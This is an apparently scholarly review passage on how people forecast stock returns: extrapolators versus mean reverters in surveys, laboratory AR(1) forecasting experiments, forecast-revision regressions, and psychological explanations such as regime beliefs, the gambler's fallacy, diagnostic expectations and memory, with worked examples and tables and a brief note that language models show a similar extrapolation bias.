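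Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. With three, most extrapolators and mean reverters fell into a single group that extrapolated slightly on average. With four, the sophisticates no longer had their own group, and about two thirds of them joined the pessimists. With seven, some groups were small and had unstable forecasts, and with fifteen, one group had only 22 members. Von Gaudecker and Wogrolly chose five, the smallest number that kept economically different people apart. This is sensible, but it is a judgment about which differences matter. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa designed the method to approximate differences that vary continuously, so finding five groups is not evidence that five kinds of people exist.

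A more serious concern is that chance alone can make people look like extrapolators or mean reverters. The algorithm sorts people partly by whether their answers happened to rise or fall with the market, and the second step then measures that same relationship on the same data.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. A typical member's expected return varied over time with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If that variation were unrelated to the market, the estimated response to a strong month over 26 waves would still differ from zero by chance, with a standard error of 5.5/√26, or about 1.1 points. Splitting people by the sign of this estimate would produce "extrapolators" with an average response of about 0.9 and "mean reverters" with an average of about -0.9. K-means uses other information too, so chance would contribute less than that, but the reported responses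 are also smaller, at 0.72 and -0.53. Members of these two groups also changed their answers most over time and contradicted themselves more often than pessimists or sophisticates did, as one would expect of people who answer carelessly.

One result in the appendix suggests that the extrapolators are a real group and not a product of chance sorting. Extrapolators who followed the stock market responded 0.63 points more to a strong month than those who didn't. This difference makes sense if they were really extrapolating, since that requires knowing what the market has done, but chance sorting wouldn't explain it. Among mean reverters, neither following the market nor any of the other five characteristics tested made a significant difference, so the evidence for that group is weaker.

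Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting people on half of their answers and measuring the response on the other half, or by using separate data. Andersen, Dimmock and colleagues used separate data in *Extrapolators and Contrarians*, comparing people's forecasting habits in laboratory experiments with official records of the same people's share trades. On average their subjects extrapolated, but a large minority were contrarians. Extrapolators tended to buy shares that had done well, while contrarians tended to buy shares that had done badly. Chance errors in the laboratory measure would have weakened this link, so it is good evidence that both kinds of people exist.

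### Extrapolators and contrarians among Gallup's investors

Atmaz, Gulen and colleagues (2024), in *Contrarians, Extrapolators, and Stock Market Momentum and Reversal*, sorted the investors in the Gallup survey and found that about 60% were extrapolators, roughly 20% were contrarians and roughly 20% were what they call unbiased. The Dutch result was almost the reverse, with 60% of people hardly responding to past returns.

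Gallup interviewed a new sample every month, so nobody can see how one investor's forecast changed. Researchers can sort these investors only by comparing a single forecast from each with the market's recent performance. As described above for a single wave, this makes all optimists look like extrapolators and all pessimists look like contrarians after a good year. The survey also began during the boom of the late 1990s, when good years were common.

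Suppose no investor responds to past returns, and their forecasts are spread around 9.5% with a standard deviation of 10 points, about what Vissing-Jorgensen found among Gallup's investors. If a researcher counts forecasts within 2.5 points of 9.5% as unbiased, 20% of investors will fall in that range, 40% will look like extrapolators and 40% like contrarians. The reported split was 60% extrapolators to 20% contrarians, so Gallup's investors as a group did lean towards extrapolation, as Greenwood and Shleifer had found. But sorting investors by a single answer can produce large groups of both kinds where none exist.

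Atmaz and colleagues found that contrarians put more weight than extrapolators on the most recent market performance, and that their expectations were less persistent and corrected more quickly. Similarly, mean reverters in the RAND data responded only to the latest month. This difference may help explain why share prices show momentum over months and reversal over years, a pattern that the market model of Atmaz and colleagues reproduces. In the model, contrarians expect a fall after a good run and hold the price down. They soon drop this view, so the price keeps rising, and it falls back only later, when the extrapolators lose their optimism.

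### Why the shares differ

| Study | People and period | How it sorts them | Random-walk | Persistence | Mean-reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominitz and Manski, 2005 | US public, 2002–04 | Two answers close to an ideal forecaster's | At most 7.6% | At most 4.5% | At most 2.8% |
| Dominitz and Manski, 2011 | US public, 2002–04 | Direction of change between two answers | 27% | 41% | 32% |
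| Heiss and colleagues | Dutch public, 2004–16 | Direction of change | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| Heiss and colleagues | Dutch public, 2004–16 | Mixture model with three types | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| von Gaudecker and Wogrolly | US public, 2008–16 | Clustering on fourteen features | 64% (three groups) | 17% | 19% |
| Atmaz and colleagues | US investors, Gallup | Forecasts and past market performance | 20% ("unbiased") | 60% | 20% |

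The estimated shares depend more on the method than on the country or the decade. The direction-of-change method gives nearly the same shares for Americans in 2002–04 and the Dutch in 2004–16, with 41% and 44% expecting persistence. A mixture model applied to the same Dutch data puts that share at 21%. The two studies that follow people over many waves and allow for noise both find that roughly a fifth of the public extrapolates strongly enough to stand out and another fifth expects trends to reverse.

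The random-walk column varies so much because the studies define the label differently. The mixture model classifies people as random-walk types if their forecasts respond weakly to returns, whatever they usually forecast. The 64% in the RAND panel therefore includes pessimists who expect the market to fall nearly 6% a year and people who have no view at all. Only the sophisticates, who are 26% of the sample, forecast something near the historical average, as the random-walk type is supposed to. That share is close to the 20% of Gallup's investors whom Atmaz and colleagues call unbiased.

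The high share of people classified as expecting persistence in the Gallup data may also reflect who took part. Gallup interviewed only people with savings, who probably know more about recent returns than the general public. In the RAND panel, three quarters of members owned no shares outside retirement accounts and fewer than half followed the market. Someone who doesn't know that the market rose 20% last year can't extrapolate from that rise, even if inclined to.

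## Testing forecasters on series with a known rule

Nobody knows exactly how strongly stock returns are autocorrelated, so a survey can show that people raise their forecasts after a good year but not whether they raise them too much. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher chooses the rule that generates the series and can calculate the best forecast for every round. Participants see the past values on a screen, so they don't have to guess them, and they earn more if they forecast well. They can also make dozens of forecasts in fifteen minutes, while the Dutch panel took twelve years to collect eight waves of answers.

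### From forecasts to implied persistence

Most of these experiments use an AR(1) process, and experimenters call its autocorrelation r the persistence of the series. A series with a persistence of 0 is pure noise around its mean, and one with a persistence of 1 is a random walk.

If the persistence is 0.2 and the last value was 10 above the mean, the best forecast is 2 above the mean. A forecaster who predicts 6 above the mean is behaving as if the persistence were 0.6.

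One forecast proves little, because the person might have said 6 out of optimism or carelessness. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and regress them on the last value:

forecast = a + implied persistence × last value + error

Implied persistence is another name for the extrapolation coefficient b. One person made the following five forecasts for a series with a mean of 0 and a persistence of 0.2.

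| Last value | Best forecast | Person's forecast | Last value × person's forecast | Last value squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 100 |
| -20 | -4 | -10 | 200 | 400 |
| 30 | 6 | 20 | 600 | 900 |
| -10 | -2 | -3 | 30 | 100 |
| -10 | -2 | -7 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | | 6 | 960 | 1,600 |

The last values average zero, so the slope is 960/1,600, or 0.6. The constant a is the average forecast, 1.2, which measures the person's general optimism.

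The payment rule has to make the best forecast the most profitable one. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, scored each forecast like this:

score = 100 × (1 - size of the error / 20), or 0 if that is negative

A forecast that misses by 5 earns 75 points. One that misses by at least 20, which is the standard deviation of the chance term, earns nothing. Because the chance term is as likely to be positive as negative, participants can't raise their expected score by moving away from the best forecast. Online participants received $1.80 for taking part, plus $1 for every 600 points. A perfect forecaster could expect about 2,800 points, worth a little under $5.

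### Bias and true persistence

Landier and colleagues ran their experiments on more than 1,600 people, most recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the baseline experiment, they gave each participant a series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, chosen at random. Participants saw 40 past values. Then, in each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and saw the actual result.

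About 90% of participants scored below a simple statistical program that fitted a straight line to the same past values, and the average score was 26% lower than the program's. Participants improved little over forty rounds of feedback. In a separate test, the researchers told some people that their series had the same properties as US stock returns, economic growth, inflation or house prices. Their forecasts were much like those of people who saw the same kinds of series without the labels.

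Landier, Ma and Thesmar then joined Afrouzi and Kwon to study how the bias varies. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants overreacted, moving their forecasts further in response to the latest value than the series justified. The 2021 version gives the implied persistence for each group and counts 207 people in the baseline experiment (Landier and colleagues had counted 270).

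| True persistence | Implied persistence | Gap | Best forecast plus 45% of the latest surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.99 | -0.01 | 1.00 |

When the true persistence was 0.2, people reacted to the latest value about three times as strongly as they should have. When it was 0.8, they reacted only 14% too strongly, and on a random walk they were almost exactly right. People noticed that some series were more persistent than others but adjusted too little for the difference.

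The last column shows that one simple rule comes close to reproducing all six results. The forecaster makes the best forecast and then adds 45% of the latest surprise, which is the difference between the latest value and the best forecast of it. Surprises make up a share 1 - r² of the variance of an AR(1) series, so a regression on these forecasts would give an implied persistence of r + 0.45 × (1 - r²). Landier and colleagues had used a model of this kind and found that people reacted about equally strongly to surprises at every level of persistence. That fits with the gap between implied and actual persistence shrinking as persistence rises, because surprises then make up less of the latest value.

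Other researchers have found the same pattern with different series. Reimers and Harvey (2011) reported that people overestimate the persistence of series that have little of it. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) asked participants to forecast the next day's demand for a product, and measured how far they moved their forecasts towards the latest figure, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gives the human averages as 0.59 in a stable market, where the right answer was 0, and 0.89 in an unstable one, where it was 0.94. People therefore overreacted a great deal when demand was stable and underreacted slightly when it kept shifting, so a study can find either bias depending on the series it uses.

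### Training, pay and careless answers

People might overreact because they don't know what kind of process generates the series. To test this, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues recruited 204 MIT undergraduates in electrical engineering and computer science. They told about half of them that the series was an AR(1) process, without revealing its persistence, and told the rest only that the process was stable and random. They report in their *Internet Appendix* that when the true persistence was 0.2, the forecasts implied a persistence of 0.65 for students who knew the process was AR(1) and 0.56 for the others. When the true persistence was 0.6, the figures were 0.88 and 0.86. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both groups did about as badly as the general public.

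In a later experiment, 419 people each completed 40 rounds at a high rate of pay and 40 at a low one, in random order. Their overreaction and their scores were about the same at both rates. Overreaction was also similar for men and women, for people under and over 35, and for people with and without a college degree.

Overreaction to the latest value explains only a small part of participants' shortfall in earnings. When the true persistence was 0.2, the latest value accounted for only 29% of the variation in forecasts. The rest was scatter with a standard deviation of about 20 points, as large as that of the random shocks in the series. A rough calculation for forecasts of the next value suggests that overreaction alone would put a forecaster's score about 7% below the best possible, and overreaction and scatter together about 29% below. Participants in the baseline experiment averaged 2,004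 points out of a possible 2,800, a shortfall of about 28%.

Some of the scatter comes from optimism or attention to older values, but much of it is probably carelessness, since people spent about ten seconds on each round. Classifying one person therefore takes many rounds, even in the laboratory.

### Longer horizons

Afrouzi and colleagues also asked people to forecast further ahead. The best forecast for h periods ahead is the mean plus r^h times the last deviation from it, so it approaches the mean quickly as h grows. The table shows forecasts for a series with a true persistence r of 0.6 and a last value 10 above the mean.

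| Periods ahead | Best forecast | Forecast if the persistence were 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Participants' forecasts of this kind of series one period ahead implied a persistence of 0.85. Their longer forecasts stayed even further from the mean than the values in the last column, which show what they would have forecast if their only mistake had been to misjudge the persistence. When the researchers converted each forecast into a persistence per period, the figure was higher for longer horizons. They tested five periods ahead with 128 people and ten periods ahead with 184.

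This is consistent with the Gallup survey, in which investors' ten-year forecasts moved much less than their one-year forecasts. A long-range forecast can respond less to the latest value than a short-range one and still overreact, because the latest value should hardly affect it.

### How far the results apply to the stock market

Laboratory participants overreacted most, with a b of 0.45, when the series had an autocorrelation close to zero, as yearly stock returns do. Surveys of investors give an average b of only 0.03 to 0.23. This is probably because laboratory participants have no information except the series, while some survey respondents don't know what the market did last year, some are thinking about the economy, and some expect a reversal. The experiments are strong evidence that people tend to read too much into the latest value, but they can't show how much an ordinary investor's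 forecast changes after the market returns 20% in a year.

These experiments can't show whether people would notice a series that tends to reverse, because none of the six series had negative persistence, so a contrarian forecast was never the right answer. Landier and colleagues found no sign that different people were using substantially different rules. Andersen and colleagues, who linked laboratory forecasts to Danish investors' trades, found a large minority of contrarians, so a simple AR(1) task may miss differences that appear elsewhere.

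### Forecast revisions, and the same test on language models

Outside the laboratory, the true rule is unknown, so researchers often look at how people revise their forecasts instead. They take two forecasts of the same outcome, one made earlier and one later, and run this regression:

outcome - later forecast = constant + coefficient × (later forecast - earlier forecast) + error

A coefficient of -0.25 means that when people raise a forecast by one point, the outcome tends to fall a quarter of a point short of the new forecast, so a negative coefficient is a sign of overreaction. Papers often call this coefficient b, but it isn't the extrapolation coefficient. Bordalo, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer estimated it for professional forecasts of 22 economic and financial series and found that it was generally negative, and more negative for less persistent series.

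Careless answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose a series is pure noise and a forecaster always gives the mean plus a small random slip. A slip that raises the later forecast by one point raises the revision by one point and lowers the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) by the same amount. A slip in the earlier forecast changes only the revision. If both kinds of slip are equally large, the coefficient is -0.5, however small they are. In a persistent series, real news also moves the forecasts, which brings the coefficient closer to zero. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that noise makes the coefficient negative and prefer implied persistence wherever the true rule is known.

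AI language models also tend to extrapolate. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the AR(1) task to Qwen3-32B, a model that researchers can download and modify. Its revision coefficient ran from -0.456 at a persistence of 0 to -0.260 at a persistence of 1. This is much the same pattern as in people, though random scatter could contribute to it here too. They also showed the model twelve months of returns for S&P 500 companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Each extra point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.394 points. After further training on examples of good forecasts, the revision coefficients were no longer statistically different from zero, and the response to the latest month's return became -0.120, in line with the tendency of individual stocks to reverse from one month to the next. Bini, Cong and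 colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models released by 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated persistence as people do, while larger models from the same companies came close to the true value.

### Price charts and steady trends

Investors more often look at a chart of prices than at a series that hovers around a fixed mean. Werner De Bondt's 1993 paper *Betting on Trends* studied this situation. According to the summary of earlier experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, 27 people saw 48 past values of a series that behaved almost like a random walk, then forecast 7 and 13 periods ahead for little pay. These novices expected both rises and falls in prices to continue. However, the ranges of possible prices they gave were skewed the other way, so after a rise they left more room for a fall than for a further gain.

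Experts seemed to do the opposite. De Bondt had earlier found that economists in the Livingston Survey tended to be pessimistic about share prices after long rises and optimistic after long falls. But the novices had little more than a chart to go on, while the economists knew the date, the news and how expensive shares were, so expertise may not explain the difference.

Other research seems to contradict the finding that people overreact. Michael Lawrence, Nigel Harvey and other forecasting researchers showed people series that rose or fell steadily, with some noise, and asked them to continue the line. People usually drew it less steeply than the data justified, which the researchers call trend damping. If sales have been rising by 10 a month and have just reached 200, a typical forecaster might expect 207 next month and 213 the month after, instead of 210 and 220.

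People can both overestimate persistence and flatten trends, because both errors put their forecast too close to the last value.

| Series | Best forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a mean of 100, with a persistence of 0.2 | 102 | 106 |
| Rises by 10 each period | 120 | 116 |

Someone who starts from the last value and adjusts too little will forecast too high in the first series, which should fall towards its mean, and too low in the second, which should keep rising along its trend.

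Starting from the last value and adjusting too little can't be the whole explanation, because Harvey and Reimers found in 2013 that people drew very shallow trends too steeply. People also flattened steep trends when each person made only one forecast, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen other series in the same session. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect trends like those they usually meet in life, which tend to be moderate and to level off.

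The same share-price forecast can count as damping a trend or as extrapolating, depending on the comparison. Suppose an index has risen from 100 to 120 in a year and someone expects 135 next year. Continued 20% growth would take the index to 144, so this person has damped the trend. But their forecast return of 12.5% is above the long-run average of 9.5%, so they are also extrapolating, with a b of 3/10.5, or about 0.29. Given the same answers, a study that asks people to extend a price chart could report trend damping, and one that compares returns could report extrapolation.

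Flattening a trend is often good forecasting. Sales growth slows as a market fills up, competitors copy a successful product, and traders buy into a rising price until little profit is left. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie built this idea into a statistical method that makes trends fade as it forecasts further ahead. Such methods have since done well in forecasting competitions against methods that extend trends in a straight line. People who flatten a trend in an experiment look biased partly because the experimenter has guaranteed that the trend will last, which nobody can do for a real market.

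Overestimating persistence can be defended in a similar way, since many familiar quantities, such as prices and temperatures, do stay close to their last value. The defence is weaker for the AR(1) experiments, because participants had 40 past values to learn from. Afrouzi and colleagues calculated that someone who estimated the rule from the values on the screen would score within 0.3% of someone who knew it.

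## Finding out why a person expects continuation or reversal

An expectation type describes how a person's forecast responds to past returns, but not why. Two people might both forecast a 14% return after a year of 20% returns, one because they think the market is in a winning phase and the other because they have read that companies are making good profits. Their forecasts would look the same in a survey, but would differ if returns turned choppy, or if profits fell while share prices kept rising. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations, and choosing between them requires situations in which they predict different forecasts.

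### Belief in switching regimes

Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny (1998), in *A model of investor sentiment*, describe an investor who thinks the world alternates between a reversing regime and a trending one. In their example, a company's earnings rise or fall by the same amount each year, and both directions are equally likely whatever happened before, but the investor doesn't know this. The investor thinks a move has a 1/3 chance of repeating the direction of the last one in the reversing regime and a 3/4 chance in the trending regime. They also think that each year a reversing regime has a 10% chance of switching to a trending one, and a trending regime has a 30% chance of switching back.

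The investor uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after seeing evidence, to judge which regime is under way. Suppose they think the two are equally likely, and earnings then rise for the second year in a row. They first allow for a possible switch, which puts the chance of the reversing regime at

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

They then weigh each regime by how often it produces a repeated move:

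reversing: 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2

trending: 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3

The new chance of the reversing regime is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40%, down from 50%. If earnings had fallen instead, the same calculation would have raised that chance to 80%. After the second rise, the investor puts the chance of a third rise at 52.5%.

Barberis and his co-authors follow this investor through twenty random moves in earnings. At one point, earnings alternate between rises and falls for four years, go through a short stretch with no clear pattern, and then rise five times in a row. The last column below is calculated from their numbers.

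| Rises in a row | Belief in the reversing regime | Expected chance of another rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 74% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 56% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 44% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 36% | 53.5% |

The same person appears to expect mean-reversion after two rises and persistence after five. With these settings they lean towards reversal most of the time, and even after an endless run of rises they would put the chance of another at no more than about 55%. They never learn that the moves are random, because they don't consider that possibility.

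The model reproduces momentum and later reversal in share prices. In a simulated market of 2,000 companies, those with one year of good news earned 3.9 percentage points more over the next year than those with one year of bad news, while those with four good years earned 3.1 points less than those with four bad ones. The simulation shows that such beliefs could explain prices, but it doesn't show that anyone holds them. Barberis and colleagues say psychological evidence motivated the model but doesn't determine its details, such as how long a run of good or bad news has to be before people overreact.

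The model predicts that the same latest move will lead to different forecasts depending on how often earlier moves reversed. Bloomfield and Hales (2002), in *Predicting the next step of a random walk*, tested this in a laboratory by asking people to predict series that moved at random. As predicted, participants expected the latest move to continue when the series had rarely reversed, and did so less when it had reversed often.

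Later evidence weakens the case. *Predicting the unpredictable*, by Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, reports the same result when participants forecast random walks, but not when they forecast real stock prices. Real charts contain moves of different sizes, which may distract people from counting reversals.

Asparouhova, Hertzel and Lemmon raised a more basic problem with the regime explanation. In the table above, the expected chance of a reversal falls with every extra rise, but in their experiments it increased at first as the run got longer, as Rabin and Vayanos (2010) point out in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*. A mistaken idea about randomness can produce that pattern, but a belief in regimes can't.

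### Expecting short runs to balance out

Tversky and Kahneman used the phrase "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that even a small sample should closely resemble the population it comes from. Someone who believes this expects ten coin flips to contain about five heads, so after three heads they think a tail is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Rabin and Vayanos estimated its strength from an experiment in which people made up sequences of coin flips. After three heads in a row, people wrote down another head only 30% of the time.

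People also act on this belief when something is at stake. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) describes a study by Gold and Hester in which students watched an experimenter flip a coin with a red and a black side and heard that it had just landed on red four times in a row. Each student could take 70 points for certain or win 100 points if the next flip showed a particular colour. Of the students who needed red, 24 of 29 took the 70 points, compared with 8 of 30 who needed black. The gap was smaller when the coin had "rested" for 24 minutes, with 18 of 32 who needed red taking the 70 points, compared with 13 of 29 who needed black.

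Lottery players behave similarly. New Jersey's three-digit lottery splits the prize money among the winners, so unpopular numbers pay more. From 1988 to 1992, numbers that won again within a week paid an average of $349, compared with $260 for numbers that hadn't won in the previous eight weeks. There were only eight repeats within a week, but payouts fell steadily as the gap between wins grew. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) also found that participants who were paid for accuracy exaggerated how often short sequences would balance.

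The gambler's fallacy by itself predicts only reversal. In Rabin's model, the same belief can also make people expect continuation. His example is financial analysts, who may be bad, average or good, with a 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 chance of success each year. The three types are equally common. A person with the gambler's fallacy imagines that each analyst draws yearly results from a box of four tickets without putting them back, and gets a new box every two years. The box holds three successes for a good analyst, two for an average one and one for a bad one.

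After one successful year, the chances that the analyst is bad, average or good are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The bad analyst's box has no successes left, the average one has 1 in 3 and the good one has 2 in 3, so the believer puts the chance of a second success at

1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 44%

If the second year is a success anyway, the believer is surprised. The believer thinks a bad analyst could never succeed two years in a row and an average one seldom would, and so puts the probability that the analyst is good at 75%. The correct figure is 64%. The third year uses a new box, so the believer's forecast of another success is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 3/4, or 69%.

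| Successful years so far | Correct chance of success next year | Believer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 58% | 44% |
| Two | 64% | 69% |

The believer expects a reversal after one success and too much continuation after two. The box that refills every two years is artificial, as Rabin acknowledges, and it makes forecasts jump between odd and even years. Rabin and Vayanos replaced it with a smoother model, in which each result is the sum of luck and an underlying state, such as a fund manager's skill. The person wrongly thinks that luck tends to reverse, so when a long run doesn't reverse, they decide that the state has changed. The person therefore tends to expect reversal after short runs and continuation after long ones.

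Expectations also depend on what people think is producing the results. Someone who knows that the underlying average is constant, as with a fair coin, keeps expecting reversals however long the run. Rabin and Vayanos's estimates imply that after a result 10 points above average, this person expects the next to be about 2 points below average, an extrapolation coefficient of about -0.2. Someone who thinks the average can change, and that each change lasts for a while, will come to believe in a "hot hand", the idea that a player or manager is on a winning streak. The same investor could therefore expect reversals in the index and continuation in fund returns.

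Some direct evidence suggests that an expectation of reversal can turn into an expectation of continuation. In a 1961 experiment, Edwards asked 120 air force trainees to predict a random sequence of 1,000 signals, without telling them how it was generated. Their first 200 predictions showed the gambler's fallacy, and their last 600 showed the opposite pattern. But Rabin doubts that even the early predictions show the fallacy, because when both signals were equally common, participants tended from the start to predict the signal that had just appeared.

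Belief in the hot hand may not always be a fallacy. Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) proved in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* that a standard way of measuring streaks is biased. Suppose many people each flip a fair coin three times and calculate the share of heads among the flips that came right after a head. For people with at least one head in the first two flips, the average share is 5/12 (about 42%), rather than 50%. Researchers who average such shares over short records will therefore find reversal in random data and may miss real streaks. A person who judges from short stretches of experience could come to expect reversals in the same way.

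### Overweighting what the news makes more likely

Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory of diagnostic expectations starts from the idea that people judge an outcome by how typical it seems of the situation. An outcome seems typical when the latest news has made it more likely than it was, even if it is still unlikely. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, set out the formula:

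believed chance = true chance × (true chance / reference chance)^θ × Z

The reference chance is how likely the outcome would be without the news. θ measures the strength of the distortion, and people with a θ of 0 have accurate beliefs. Z makes the believed chances add up to 100%. Here is an example with a θ of 1, in which good news halves the chance of a slump and doubles the chance of a boom.

| Outcome | Reference chance | True chance | True × ratio | Believed chance |
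|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10% | 20% | 0.40 | 35% |
| Ordinary year | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 61% |
| Slump | 20% | 10% | 0.05 | 4% |

If beliefs follow a bell curve whose width the news doesn't change, the formula reduces to

forecast = best forecast + θ × (best forecast - forecast before the news)

If yearly returns have an autocorrelation of 0.1, a 20% return one year raises the best forecast for the next from 9.5% to 10.55%, and someone with a θ of 1 forecasts 11.6%. Their extrapolation coefficient is 0.2, twice the correct 0.1.

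In this theory, people only exaggerate patterns that exist. If returns had no autocorrelation, a 20% year would contain no news about the next one, and the person would forecast 9.5% like anyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the AR(1) experiments. With a θ of 1, the gap between implied and true persistence should be zero when the true persistence is 0, peak at about 0.38 when it is near 0.6, and fall back to zero for a random walk. But the gap that Afrouzi and colleagues measured was largest when the true persistence was 0. The theory might still describe how investors react to news about companies, because some of that news is informative. The negative revision coefficients in professional forecasts are also consistent with it.

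Frydman and Stillwagon tested diagnostic expectations on professionals. They regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions for 24 individual forecasters of American inflation between 1969 and 2014. If θ and the rest of the model were fixed, the coefficients should have stayed the same over the years, but they shifted abruptly. Frydman and Stillwagon also rejected versions of the regime-switching model and of fully rational forecasting for the same reason. Their result may therefore be evidence against assuming that people forecast in one unchanging way for 45 years, more than against diagnostic expectations in particular. It also concerns inflation, not share prices.

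### Memory and personal experience

Afrouzi and colleagues attribute the pattern in their experiments to the limits of working memory. The latest value is easy to remember, while recalling and averaging older ones takes effort, so a person's estimate of the long-run mean shifts towards the latest value. Suppose it shifts 45% of the way. In a series with a persistence of 0.6, the one-period forecast then responds to the latest value with a coefficient of 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.78, instead of 0.6. Five periods ahead, the coefficient is 0.49, when it should be 0.08. Overreaction is worse for less persistent series and longer horizons, which matches both of their findings.

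Malmendier and Nagel studied how memories of stock returns affect people decades later. In 2011 they reported that people who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns. Their main data came from a survey of American households' finances between 1960 and 2007. They compared people of different ages in the same year to remove the effects of events that affected everyone at once, and they controlled for the direct effect of age.

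In one model, people average the returns since their birth, giving the most weight to recent years. If the weights decline in a straight line to zero at birth, slightly more slowly than the model's estimates imply, last year's return has a weight of 2 divided by the person's age, or 6.7% for a 30-year-old and 3.3% for a 60-year-old. A return of -20% instead of 9.5% then lowers the average by about 2 percentage points for the younger person and 1 for the older one.

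These numbers correspond to b values of about 0.07 and 0.03, close to the coefficients of 0.09 and 0.03 for Gallup's investors and the finance chiefs. But Greenwood and Shleifer estimate that a return loses about 90% of its influence within a year, while in Malmendier and Nagel's model its influence fades over decades. Both could be right, since comparing ages within one year can't detect a burst of optimism that everyone shares, and averaging over all ages hides most of the differences between generations.

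Experience can explain why a 30-year-old reacts more to recent returns than a 60-year-old, but not why two 30-year-olds differ. Vissing-Jorgensen's finding that investors' forecasts rose with their own portfolio returns helps a little, because people of the same age may have earned very different returns. Neither memories of the market nor memories of one's own returns can explain why someone expects a reversal. If a forecast is an average of remembered returns, remembering a good year can only raise it, however strong the memory.

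### How people think the stock market works

Some people may extrapolate because they don't understand that share prices adjust to news. Suppose a company earns $5 a share every year and pays it all out, and its shares cost $100, so they return 5%. Investors then learn that it will earn $6 a share every year from now on, and they bid the price up to $120. Anyone who buys at that price still earns 5%, but a person who overlooks the price increase will think that the shares now return 6%.

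Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart (2023), in *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, looked for this mistake by asking people about old news. Participants read two scenarios about the same company, each with news that was four weeks old. In one pair, for example, Nike either kept an existing supplier partnership or secured a new one that would cut its costs. Participants said in which scenario the share's expected return would be higher and explained their answer in their own words. Across all their surveys and experiments, the researchers interviewed more than 11,000 households and investors.

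| Group | Expected higher returns after old good news, or lower returns after old bad news |
|---|---|
| General public (US and Germany) | 50% to 80%, depending on the scenario |
| Retail investors and financial advisers | About 75% |
| Fund managers | About 51% |

About 70% of the academic experts predicted no difference. A typical expert wrote that the effect on profits "should already be reflected in the current price". Most people in the other groups talked about sales, costs or profit margins instead, but only 34% of fund managers did. Around 40% of the public still expected a difference in yearly returns four years later.

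These answers might have reflected a more sophisticated view, such as a belief that markets are slow to absorb news. To check this, Andre and colleagues told some American households to assume that the price already fully reflected the news, or that risk was the same in both scenarios. Neither instruction significantly reduced the share who expected higher returns, and neither did drawing people's attention to the trading and price changes of the past four weeks. People knew that the price had moved but didn't see why this would cancel the benefit of the higher earnings, and explaining why changed some answers.

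The mistake leads to extrapolation because a good year for shares often reflects good news about profits, and someone who thinks that good profits mean good returns will expect another strong year. In a German household panel, people who made the mistake in the old-news question were more likely to forecast high returns after high past returns, and when they expected the economy to grow. This is a correlation, and people who know little about finance may make the mistake and extrapolate for separate reasons.

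One of Greenwood and Shleifer's results also counts against this explanation. If people extrapolate only because they look at profits, past returns shouldn't matter much once a regression includes earnings growth, but earnings growth was the variable that explained little. However, members of the RAND panel said they mostly thought about the economy when forecasting, so the mistake may matter more among the general public than among Gallup's investors.

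The academics' view leads to random-walk forecasts, while someone who thinks investors get carried away by good news should expect prices to fall back. But Andre and colleagues found that the forecasts of households and financial advisers were only weakly related to their beliefs about whether other investors overreact or underreact.

### Which observation separates them

The explanations overlap after a single good year, so a researcher needs to vary something else.

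| Explanation | Can it produce mean-reversion types? | Observation that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Switching regimes | Yes, after returns that have often reversed | The expected chance of a reversal falls with every repeated move |
| Law of small numbers | Yes, after short runs, or when the person thinks nothing has changed | The expected chance of a reversal first rises and then falls as a run gets longer, and it depends on what the person thinks produces the results |
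| Diagnostic expectations | Only if returns really do reverse | No reaction to a series with zero autocorrelation |
| Working memory | No | Overreaction grows with the forecast horizon |
| Lifetime experience | No | People of different ages react differently in the same month |
| Overlooking price changes | No, though a belief that markets overreact could | Four-week-old news still changes the forecast |

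The quickest test is to show a person runs of different lengths. Suppose someone puts the chance of another good month at 45% after one good month, 38% after three and 60% after six. The dip after three months rules out a belief in switching regimes and fits the law of small numbers. A second check would be to present the same numbers as a fund manager's results and then as a coin's, since only the fund manager's should lead to a belief in a hot hand. Each person would have to see every run length many times, because the RAND panel's answers varied between rounds by more than that dip.

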